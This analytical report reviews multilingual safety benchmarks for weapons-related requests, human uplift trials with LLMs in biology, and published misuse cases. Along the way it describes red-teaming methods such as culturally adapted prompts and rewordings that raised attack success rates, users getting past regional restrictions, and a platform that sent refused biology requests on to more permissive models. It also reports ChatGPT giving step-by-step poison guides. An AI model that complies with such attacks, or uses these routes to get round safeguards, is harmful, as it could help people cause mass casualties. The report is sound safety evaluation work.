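The results in the table conflict less with ROK-FORTRESS when similar models and prompts are compared. The table covers only small open models, tested with prompts that contain no added tricks, and ROK-FORTRESS found that open models were more compliant in Korean under similar conditions. The remaining disagreement is about the scenario's setting. In ROK-FORTRESS, moving Korean-language scenarios to Korea lowered the risk score for 11 of the 14 models, while in CAGE the adapted prompts were more effective than direct translations on every model.

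The two studies use "adapted" differently, however. Translators for ROK-FORTRESS replaced an American institution with its Korean counterpart and kept the rest of the request. CAGE rewrites the whole request around Korean material, so its prompts may succeed because they are more detailed and realistic, not because they are set in Korea. *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* later used CAGE's method in Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer. Adapted prompts beat direct translations in all 16 combinations of language and model, by 9.3 points on average. This strengthens the evidence for small open models, but it doesn't show whether the setting or the added detail caused the difference, or how larger closed models would respond.

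The other study, *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026), combines Korean text with images. It has 14,135 samples in 11 categories, including 1,162 on weapons in general. In one comparison, Qwen3-VL 8B gave harmful answers to 37.4% of directly translated requests and 40.1% of requests with Korean references added. The difference is small, and the comparison covers only one model and a sixth of an older English test set.

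The rest of KSAFE-MM offers little evidence that Korean content makes models less safe. One half adapts general harms from English, and the other starts from Korean social and historical controversies. Averaged over the 12 models, the attack success rate is 38% on the general half and 31% on the Korean one. Kim, An and colleagues rightly do not attribute this gap to culture, because the halves use different topics, images and question formats. Rewording made a much larger difference. For Gemma 27B, one kind raised the rate on the Korean half from 13.4% to 74.2%.

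Like ROK-FORTRESS, KSAFE-MM found that greater safety came with more refusals. A version of HyperCLOVA X had the lowest attack success rate on the Korean half, 10.4%, but refused 51.0% of the requests. A.X-4.0-VL-Light, another Korean model, refused only 2.0% and gave harmful answers to 43.0%.

### Other languages

Korean has plenty of training text, several domestic developers and a government institute that tests models, a combination few languages share. Korean weapons requests may also be unusual because so much writing about weapons and Korea concerns the North Korean nuclear programme, and models may have learned to respond cautiously when the two topics appear together. The same may not be true of Portuguese or Hausa.

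To test languages other than Korean, Lee and colleagues ran 13 models on MultiJail. The average rate of unsafe answers was 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, and 24.5% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The difference was close to zero for most of the large models, but 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. They marked the gaps for Mistral and Qwen3 (1.5 points) as statistically significant, but not Llama's, which is the largest of the three, so the paper's significance labels are probably unreliable.

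Mistral Large 3 shows why a Korean result cannot be used to judge a model's safety in other languages. On the adversarial prompts in ROK-FORTRESS, its risk fell more than any other model's when the language changed from English to Korean. On MultiJail, it was clearly less safe in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese than in high-resource languages. The tests differ in prompts and scoring, but a developer who had only the Korean adversarial result might conclude that this model is safer in languages other than English.

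The design could work for other pairs of languages and countries, and the translation is manageable. The Korean translators spent 10 to 25 minutes on each task without local references and 30 to 60 minutes on each task with them. At that pace, translating the 389 CBRNE tasks into another language would take roughly 120 to 260 hours, before review. Lee and colleagues have published 791 of their 1,235 tasks in full, so another team could start from them, although future models may have trained on them. Grading would be harder to adapt. The panel that worked best on the original English prompts had an F1 of 0.882 on those prompts and 0.754 on transcreated Korean, so a team working in Swahili would need its own human grades before it could trust any panel.

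## Do benchmark scores predict uplift? The trials with human novices

Unlike ROK-FORTRESS, which grades a model's answers, an uplift trial compares people who have a model with people who have only a search engine. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. There was almost no difference between the groups, although the models in the trial outscore most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

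### The laboratory trial

The 153 participants came from the Boston area and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. After everyone had received four hours of training in using language models, 76 participants were randomly assigned to a group with ordinary internet access. The other 77 also had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the safety classifiers that normally block some requests. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

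The five tasks represented the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. The first was a pipetting exercise. The next three, which formed the core sequence, were growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The fifth was measuring an amount of RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, and the staff who graded their samples did not know which group the samples came from.

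The table gives success rates in per cent. Most of the rates for individual tasks are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report. The last column shows the rates they assumed, without and with models, when deciding how many people to recruit.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) | Assumed in planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6 | 81.8 | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | – |
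| Cell culture | 55.3 | 68.8 | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 53 → 58 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4 | 15.6 | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 58.5 → 85.5 |
| Virus production | 11.8 | 18.2 | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 42 → 63 |
| RNA measurement | 6.6 | 10.4 | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | – |
| Core sequence | 6.6 | 5.2 | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 18.8 → 40.4 |

The cell culture task provides the best evidence that the models helped. Participants with models succeeded more often and, on average, about six days earlier. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant among all 153 participants (p = 0.059), but it was among the 128 who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025). The second result warrants some caution because excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, and Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests.

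The result for molecular cloning was more surprising, because the planners expected the largest gain there and had chosen the models partly for their scores on a benchmark of cloning problems. Cloning was the only individual task on which the group with models did worse, though the difference could easily be due to chance. In the chat records, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than those without, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate.

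### What nine completions can rule out

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with models and five without. The completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with models (95% interval for the difference: −9.9 to +6.9). This interval excludes both the gain of about 22 points assumed in planning and the 15 points that a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted. Very large uplift on this sequence is therefore unlikely for beginners with mid-2025 models and eight weeks.

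A smaller effect could still exist and might matter. If three more people in the group with models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.38 instead of 0.79. An increase of 6.9 percentage points, the top of the interval, would mean 69 more successes per 1,000 people who tried, which would be alarming if the product were dangerous.

Suppose access to models truly doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

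n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with models. The two constants correspond to the trial's one-sided test at the 5% level and a 90% chance of detecting the effect. With rates of 6.6% and 12.4%, the formula gives about 440 people per group, nearly six times as many as the trial had. The trial was too small because the researchers had expected far more people to finish.

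### The estimate of 1.4 times per task

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also analyzed all five tasks together. Their statistical model accounts for each participant's skill and assumes that the effects on different tasks are somewhat similar, so the estimate for a task with few successes also draws on results from the others. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of some benefit is about 86%.

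For the whole sequence of three core tasks, the same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applying the 1.42 figure to each task and multiplying would give 1.42³, or 2.9, but that assumes success on one task is independent of success on the others. In practice, a careful worker tends to do well at all of them.

The upper limit of 2.62 also shouldn't be read as a cap on how much models can help with any laboratory task, because five tasks give little information about how much the effect varies between tasks. The team added this analysis after the planned tests, so it is better treated as a reasonable estimate to check in another trial than as a second result.

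The results for partial progress were similar. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and the completion rate was higher in the group with models for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late stage has also passed the earlier ones. Still, people who got further in eight weeks might have finished with more time.

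### Fifty-seven novices at a computer

The study by Scale AI and SecureBio, which tested novices on computer-based tasks, found a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues used ten tasks from eight benchmark suites and two groups of participants. Ten people with mostly non-scientific backgrounds, such as English or film, spent two months answering written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between search alone and search with models. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program in Python worked on longer design and coding tasks, usually one each, with or without models.

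The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were also available in the laboratory trial. The table gives average scores in per cent, and a dash means that the paper's text does not state a figure.

| Test | Time limit | Search only | With models | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 1.5 hours | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 | 41.1 (average) |
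| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | – | 25.3 | 32.5 | 49.2 |
| LAB-Bench | 1.5 hours | – | 42.2 | – | 60.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4 hours | – | 27.8 | – | 21.1 (best) |
| *ABC-Bench*, one DNA-design task | 5 hours | 16.7 | 77.8 | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2 | 53.4 | – | – |

The eighth suite, World-Class Biology, allowed six hours per task, and people with models did better there too. Across the study, accuracy was about 5% without models and a little over 17% with them. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy was roughly three and a half times as high.

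Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on VCT, and the experts might have done better with the same time. The results on six of the eight suites also depend on only ten participants, those in the first group. Some people in the study had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them, and one participant's notes mention past laboratory work.

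On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of difficult academic questions, novices with models did better than any model alone. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that conversation between a person and a model helps on open-ended problems. But the researchers stopped collecting data on this test early because some participants had found questions from it posted in full online. A few leaked answers could account for part of the advantage.

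Long-Form Virology is the only suite on which models didn't help. The researchers gave both groups the main scientific paper behind the task, and they suspect that this removed most of the advantage of having a model. If so, models helped on the other tests partly by making the right information quicker to find, and they would help less wherever a beginner already has a good guide. The comparison has other flaws, including a prompt for human participants that accidentally left out a required section.

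### Refusals in the computer study

Scale AI says in its summary of the study that nearly 90% of participants indicated "no meaningful barriers" from the models' safeguards. The paper's figure is 89.6%, which the researchers inferred from notes participants wrote after each task, not from a survey question. They used a language model to search the notes for complaints about safeguards. It found complaints from 10.4% of participants with access to models, and the researchers counted the rest as having had no difficulty.

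A participant who met a refusal but didn't write about it would therefore count as having had none. The labels also look unreliable. The label for a model's refusal appears for 24.7% of participants with models and 22.1% of those without, who had no model to refuse them. The percentages appear to be fractions of 77, but the study had 57 participants, so the analysis may have counted some people more than once.

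The scores are better evidence that refusals did not stop people from getting help. A group that constantly ran into refusals could hardly have raised its VCT score from 5% to 28%. Refusals may, however, have contributed to the lack of any gain on Long-Form Virology. When the researchers gave that task to four models without a human partner, two refused most or all of the prompts.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but wrong answer might deter an attacker more than a refusal would, because an attacker recognises a refusal and tries another route. This could work, but a student with a legitimate question would also get that answer and have no way of knowing it was wrong.

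### From the screen to the bench

The two studies used several of the same models in the same year, so differences between models can't explain why one found a large effect and the other almost none. One way to see what could is to divide success into two parts:

P(success) = P(right plan) × P(carrying it out, given the right plan)

Suppose that 30% of beginners find a sound bread recipe with a search engine and 90% find one with a model, but only one in ten people with a sound recipe can knead and bake well enough to make an edible loaf. A written test of recipes would show a gain of 60 percentage points, while the share of beginners who bake an edible loaf would rise by six points, from 3% to 9%. If 80% could find a sound recipe with a search engine, that share would rise by one point.

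Both parts of the example seem to apply here. People with search alone scored 5% on VCT, partly because SecureBio had removed questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. In the laboratory, more than half of those with search alone succeeded at cell culture, a standard technique with plenty of manuals and videos. Both laboratory groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any individual model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a pipette, which are hard to convey in text.

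Hands-on skill can't be the whole explanation, however, because the models helped more with cell culture than with cloning. In cell culture, people have to keep cells free of contamination and judge their health by eye, whereas much of the difficulty in cloning lies in choosing the right DNA fragments and materials on a computer. The models' answers about cloning were often wrong, and the beginners could not tell.

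Beginners also have to supply the details that an expert has already written into a VCT question. Many of those questions come with an image, but Hong and colleagues found that 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image. The study also found no sign that participants who used the models more did better at cell culture, though the intervals are too wide to rule out a relationship.

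Mistakes also have worse consequences in the laboratory. In the computer study, participants who used models and said they were 100% sure of an answer were right only about 45% of the time. A confident mistake loses one question on a test, but in a laboratory it can ruin several days of work and leave no clear sign of which step went wrong. This difference may also explain why following the models' advice closely was associated with higher scores in the computer study but would have been a poor strategy for cloning.

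### Trials reported by developers

Amazon commissioned a much larger study of Nova 2.0 Lite from Nemesys Insights, one of the two companies behind the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark. Krishna and colleagues write that nearly 800 people took part and that the model stayed below Amazon's overall threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But it provided a "meaningful performance uplift" in planning radiological attacks, and Amazon responded with more filters and monitoring.

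With 800 participants, the study could have been far more informative than the laboratory trial, but the report gives no effect sizes, group sizes or description of what participants had to do. A model crosses Amazon's threshold only if it enables a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, so it could raise the success rate considerably and still stay below the threshold. The report attributes the results in chemistry, biology and nuclear weapons to Amazon's safety systems. That may be correct, but showing it would require also testing the model without those systems.

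*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an expert review of an earlier Amazon model. Nemesys gave Nova Premier 120 biology prompts and had three experts score each answer. The model refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the remaining 78 directly, including 44 that the experts thought it definitely should not have answered. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model had a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" for crossing the biological threshold. No participants tried to use the answers, and there was no comparison with search, so the exercise did not measure uplift in the sense of people succeeding more often.

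Anthropic ran trials with novices before releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trials found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Earlier uplift studies often had only eight to ten participants, enough to detect a very large effect but not to estimate its size. OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 was larger, with 50 doctorate-level biologists and 50 students, and found no significant gain over internet search.

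Few trials have tested models from 2026, and none of those described here had novices work in a laboratory. Reflection AI's small trial of Beam had no comparison group that used only search. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a planning exercise with 33 PhD-level biologists, in which those with a model scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37. Even the best plans were not fully workable. This is fairly good evidence that a recent model helps experts write better plans, but it doesn't show how much the same model would help a novice in the laboratory.

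### Scores beside trial results

VCT is the test most often available for models that have also been in a trial:

| Trial | VCT score | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 153 novices | o3 43.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6% | Core sequence: 5.2% with models, 6.6% without |
| Computer tasks, 57 novices | The same two models, among others | VCT questions: 27.7% with models, 5.1% without |
| Amazon, nearly 800 participants | Nova 2.0 Lite 29% | Below threshold for biology and chemistry, no effect size |
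| Reflection AI, 20 novices | Beam 52% (second version, text questions only) | Nine of ten plans scored zero, no search-only group |

In the first two rows, models with the same scores were associated with a gain of about 23 percentage points in one setting and no gain in another. A VCT score therefore can't predict uplift unless we also know the task, the users and their other resources. The last two rows include models that beat the expert average on VCT, but neither row has an uplift figure to compare with the score.

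This is far too little evidence to estimate how uplift changes as scores rise. Participants in the first two trials could switch between models, so each result reflects a set of models with different scores. It is also unclear whether VCT is the right test to use. Amazon found uplift for radiological weapons, but its report gives no benchmark score for that subject.

To estimate properly how benchmark scores relate to uplift, researchers would need to give models with low, middling and high scores to separate groups doing the same tasks. With success rates as low as those in the laboratory trial, comparing five models against a group using only search would take six groups of 440, or about 2,600 people. Measuring progress through each stage, or choosing tasks that more beginners can finish, would reduce that number. A trial on cell culture alone would be much cheaper, but it would leave out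 the steps at which most people failed.

### How much weight a high score deserves

AI Frontiers argued from the VCT results that models could give hundreds of millions of people the skills of trained virologists. The laboratory trial is the most direct test of that claim so far, and its results count against it. Participants with o3 and other leading models completed the core sequence no more often than those with only the internet.

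Real attackers would also face more obstacles than these participants, who worked in a stocked laboratory and never had to buy equipment, obtain restricted materials or hide what they were doing. Hong and colleagues split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to carry a product from one stage to the next. Since only about one person in twenty finished under those conditions, most beginners are probably limited by skill, materials and time, and a model's higher benchmark score does little to change any of these.

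A developer still has good reasons to treat a high score as a warning. The trial ran in the summer of 2025, and by the time its results came out the following February, newer models had replaced most of those it tested. A benchmark takes hours to run and is often the only evidence available before a release. The trial also studied people with almost no laboratory experience. A biology graduate who can describe a failed experiment precisely may get much more help from a model that scores well on VCT, and no laboratory trial described here has tested such people.

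The laboratory results are compatible with both no benefit and a doubling of the success rate. A doubling would be serious even from a low starting point, so it makes sense for a developer to respond to a high benchmark score by adding safeguards and running a trial. But a high score is a poor basis for estimating how many more people could make a weapon.

### The language of the trials

The laboratory trial took place in English. Hong and colleagues required participants to know enough English to follow written technical and safety protocols, so the trial excluded anyone who would have depended on a model to work in another language. The internet group could use English manuals, forums and videos, which probably made it a stronger baseline.

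Zhang and colleagues do not state their participants' first languages. The sample notes they print and the published questions from the tests they used are in English. The section on weapons in Amazon's report does not mention the language of its nearly 800 participants or their tasks. None of the three reports compares people working in different languages, so their results can't show whether models help more or less when someone asks in Korean or Hausa.

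## Uplift and misuse among people who do not work in English

As far as their reports show, all the uplift trials described so far ran in English. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum put uplift baselines for individual languages at the top of its list of future work, which suggests that its member developers do not have them yet. The evidence on whether models help people more or less outside English is therefore indirect.

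### How language changes uplift

Language affects how often people succeed at a task, both with and without a model. Suppose 10% of beginners who work in English succeed with a search engine alone and 12% succeed if they also have a model, while among beginners who work only in Hausa the figures are 4% and 9%.

| Language | Search only | With the model | Uplift | Extra successes per 1,000 people |
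|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10% | 12% | 2 points | 20 |
| Hausa | 4% | 9% | 5 points | 50 |

The model is weaker in Hausa, where only 9% of its users succeed, but it raises the success rate more than it does in English because people could find so little in Hausa without it. Switching from English to Hausa lowers the success rate by six percentage points for people without the model and by only three for people with it. Uplift is larger in Hausa whenever the switch lowers the success rate more for people without the model than for people with it.

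In this example, a developer who saw only a lower benchmark score in Hausa might wrongly conclude that the model was less of a concern in that language.

Uplift also differs from the total danger. With the model, 120 of every 1,000 English speakers succeed, compared with 90 of every 1,000 Hausa speakers. A government trying to prevent attacks would care about those totals, while a developer deciding on safeguards needs to know the uplift, which is how many successes its own model adds.

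The computer study with 57 novices suggests that the pattern in the table could be real. Models in that study seemed to help partly by making information quicker to find, which should matter most to people who search in a language with little technical material. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from a single flawed comparison.

The Forum also wants the baseline to include, besides a search engine, the resources, expertise, time and tools that a person would have without the model. In Nigeria, where most Hausa speakers live, universities teach science in English, so a Hausa-speaking microbiologist may have nearly the same baseline as an American one. The baseline falls furthest for people who speak only Hausa, and they usually have little scientific training.

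### Ways around the language barrier

Many people who don't normally work in English can still use it, whether by reading English papers, writing their own questions in English, or using translation software. Suppose the Hausa speakers in the example can translate their searches and the pages they find. Their success rate without the model might rise from 4% to 8%. They can also consult the model in English, which might raise their success rate with it from 9% to 11%. Uplift would then be three percentage points instead of five.

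A trial's result could therefore depend heavily on whether the group without the model is allowed to use translation software. If it isn't, researchers would compare 4% with 11% and find an uplift of seven points, but four of those points come from translation, which people can get free in a web browser. The Forum recommends "target-language web-search" baselines. Researchers who took that to mean searching only in the person's own language would overstate uplift for anyone who can use a translator.

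A model still has some advantages over translation software. A translated search is useful only if a beginner knows what to look for, but a model can work this out from a vague description. It can also explain an English paper in Hausa at the beginner's level, whereas translation software would leave the paper just as difficult.

The model's answers may also be worse in the other language, as Llama's drop in chemistry scores from English to Hindi suggests. Someone who can't read the English literature has fewer ways to notice a mistake. If a model's bad advice leads people away from a method they would have found by searching, fewer of them could succeed with the model than without it, and uplift would be negative.

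Practical skill also limits the effect of language. Suppose a model raises the share of beginners with a sound plan by 30 percentage points in English and 50 in Hausa, and that in both languages one in ten people with a sound plan can carry it out. Uplift is then three points in English and five in Hausa, so a 20-point gap on a written test shrinks to two points in the laboratory. The real gap could be somewhat larger, because people also learn hands-on skills from videos, more of which are in English.

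### What a trial would need

A trial in one other language would be no harder than the laboratory trial in English. With the same statistical test and 90% chance of detecting an effect, researchers would need about 410 people per group to detect a rise from 4% to 9%. They would need about 4,200 per group to detect the rise from 10% to 12% in English, because that effect is smaller.

Showing that uplift is larger in Hausa than in English is much harder. It takes four groups, with and without the model in each language, and the number of people in each is roughly:

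n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃) + p₄(1 − p₄)] / d²

Here p₁ to p₄ are the four success rates and d is the difference between the two uplifts. With the rates from the table, d is 0.03, and the formula gives about 3,000 people per group, or 12,000 in total. Nobody is likely to run a laboratory trial of that size. Written tasks would need far fewer people, since each participant can answer many questions, but would leave out the practical work.

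If researchers recruit Americans for the English groups and Hausa speakers in Nigeria for the others, the two populations will also differ in education, equipment and experience with computers. Each pair of groups would still give a fair estimate of uplift for its own population, but language might not explain the difference between the two estimates. Researchers could isolate language by randomly assigning bilingual people to work in English or Hausa, but the language barrier matters least for bilingual people.

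The simpler trial is probably more useful to a developer. In it, people work with or without the model, using whatever languages and translation tools they normally would. It would measure uplift for a real population and record which language people choose. The Forum suggests varying language, cultural context, and fluency or expertise together, because tests with fluent speakers of a single language miss much of how people behave.

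### The languages people use for technical work

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives some examples of this choice, drawn from misuse of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. An Iran-linked user developed malware over several sessions in Persian. A user in China had Claude draft a technical proposal of more than 200 pages in Chinese for a naval defence system. A procurement manager in Russia had it write emails to suppliers in English, Chinese and Russian, and wrote briefings in Russian for a director.

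People use models for weapons-related work in languages other than English, and some use several languages in one project. The procurement manager seems to have chosen each language to suit the reader. A safety test with all its prompts in Russian would resemble only part of that work.

Anthropic describes the language of the conversation itself only in the Persian case. In the other two cases, it describes the language of the finished documents, but a user can ask in English for a proposal in Chinese. These users had technical or professional experience, so beginners may behave differently. Anthropic also does not report how often each language appears among its banned accounts.

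### Five cases in biology

Anthropic argues that evaluations can show what a model can do but not whether anyone would use it to develop a weapon. It therefore published five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that could support weapons development, and says that to its knowledge no company had published such cases before.

| Research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
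|---|---|---|
| Giving a virus new or stronger properties | Later edited research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| Adapting an animal virus to mammals | Helped plan studies, analyse data and edit text over several weeks | Confined the work to weaker models |
| How a family of viruses evades immune defences | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
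| Designing molecules based on animal venoms, with the stated aim of new medicines | Helped build a database and design software | Largely did not interfere |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with research and progress reports | Largely did not interfere |

Press coverage made the safeguards look more effective than they were. The New York Times headlined its article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes the cases as five chats that the company blocked. But Anthropic writes that Claude completed the immune-evasion application and that the two toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered. The company later banned the two accounts behind the toxin projects for breaking its rules on location.

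It explains that its filter is meant to keep novices from information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The toxin researchers were trained scientists working on new compounds, which could become medicines or poisons. A refusal benchmark built around novices asking about known weapons would not have predicted how the filter handled these researchers.

Anthropic does not disclose the users' languages, countries or institutions, but it says they got around controls meant to keep out users in regions it does not serve. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* names China, Iran and Russia among the barred countries. The scientists therefore probably live where English is not the main language. But working virologists usually read papers in English, and these scientists may well have written to Claude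 in English.

Even so, some of the help they received could depend on language. In both of the cases that began with a virus and an animal study plan, Claude edited scientific text. Anthropic doesn't say which language the texts were in. If they were in English, a scientist with weak English would gain more from the editing than a native speaker would, although better prose does little to make an experiment work.

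The company calls the uplift in the animal virus case limited because the researcher could use only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which it considers incapable of expert-level biology. It based this judgement on the conversations and on what those models can do, but nobody knows how far the researcher would have got without the models. Nor does anyone know how far the grant applicant would have got without Opus 5, which drafted the application in an hour. It surely saved the applicant a lot of time, but a scientist with a laboratory and a research plan could have written an application anyway.

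### What experts made of the cases

Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, told The New York Times that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody can tell from these cases whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme.

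Koblentz points out that the pathogens already cause disease in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Military institutes also have defensive reasons to do such work. The United States, for example, funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. To judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme, he would want to know the researcher's publication record, the institution's affiliations and funding, and any other evidence that the country had such a programme.

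The users' attempts to hide their identities and locations are harder to dismiss. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can signal a weapons programme, but scientists who cannot legally get the best tools also have an ordinary reason to hide. A second expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, thought the users could be legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as their American and European colleagues.

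Anthropic would reply that harmless-looking research does not settle the matter either. It cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. This example is a good reason not to rely on a user's stated purpose, but it is not evidence that these users worked for a weapons programme, because an ordinary vaccine researcher's conversations could look the same.

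The published facts support Koblentz's reading better than Weber's. Weber's goes further than Anthropic's own, because the company says it does not assert that the scientists intended harm. Anthropic also says that the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat to which Claude contributes. The cases support the narrower claim that scientists in restricted countries want American models for sensitive research and will go to some trouble to get them.

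### The requests to ChatGPT

The people The Wall Street Journal described in July 2026 seem closer to the novices in the uplift trials. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the newspaper reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT since the previous summer how to make poisons or biological weapons. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. The Korean publisher Herald Corp reports that experts in biology and terrorism read some of the conversations and found certain answers accurate enough to be deadly.

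OpenAI treated GPT-5 as high-risk at its release in summer 2025 because the model might help people with little education create biological hazards. The company lowered that rating in the autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's safeguards have since become "significantly stronger".

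The experts judged the text of the answers, roughly as the graders of the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark did. The experts' verdict is worrying because it concerns real users with the safeguards switched on. But a student who can follow a guide on paper may still be unable to carry it out in a laboratory. According to The Decoder, it remains an open question whether chatbots create new risks or only make existing information easier to find. The banned users' conversations can't settle that question because there is no comparison group without the model.

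The users' intentions are also mostly unknown. Mediafax's *ChatGPT a oferit instrucțiuni despre crearea armelor biologice*, a Romanian summary, mentions one person who asked about a poison and said something about killing their parents. It also reports that people familiar with some of the exchanges could not tell whether the requests were real attempts or tests of what the chatbots would do. That remark may not apply to the ChatGPT conversations, because it follows a sentence about Claude, Gemini and Grok.

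Neither Herald Corp nor The Decoder mentions the users' countries or languages. Because ChatGPT has users worldwide, some of the hundreds probably wrote in languages other than English, but there is no way to tell whether they got more detailed answers or fewer refusals.

### Who ends up in the record

Both companies found these users through their own monitoring, so their counts will be skewed if their filters work better in some languages than in others. Suppose 100 people ask for the same dangerous help in English and 100 in Hausa, and the filter detects 80 of the English requests but only 40 of the Hausa ones. The company would then record twice as many people seeking this help in English as in Hausa, although the true numbers were equal.

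Location also distorts Anthropic's record. The company banned the toxin researchers for breaking its regional rules, so a scientist doing the same work from a permitted country might still have an account. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It reports no comparable search of institutions elsewhere, so the count isn't evidence that sensitive research is more common in the countries it bars.

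The number of accounts can also differ from the number of people using them. Anthropic traced the immune-evasion application to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, and the original request about strengthening a virus to a platform that served dozens of researchers. One reseller's customers could be working in several languages.

Being banned also didn't stop the platform's operator, who returned within days and changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not say which model received the requests Claude refused or whether it answered them. For these researchers, uplift depends on the best model they can still use, which in a restricted country may be an open-weight one. In ROK-FORTRESS, five open-weight models from outside Korea answered plain harmful requests more often in Korean than in English.

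Whether the public learns of such cases depends largely on the companies. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credits Anthropic with catching and publishing these cases, but stresses that it did so voluntarily. The public learned of OpenAI's cases through a newspaper.

Either company could, without identifying anyone, publish how many biology conversations its filters flagged in each widely spoken language. It would also have to publish the total number of biology conversations in each language, because otherwise the counts would mostly reflect which languages its customers speak. People who read each language would also need to check a sample of unflagged conversations to find out how much the filters miss.
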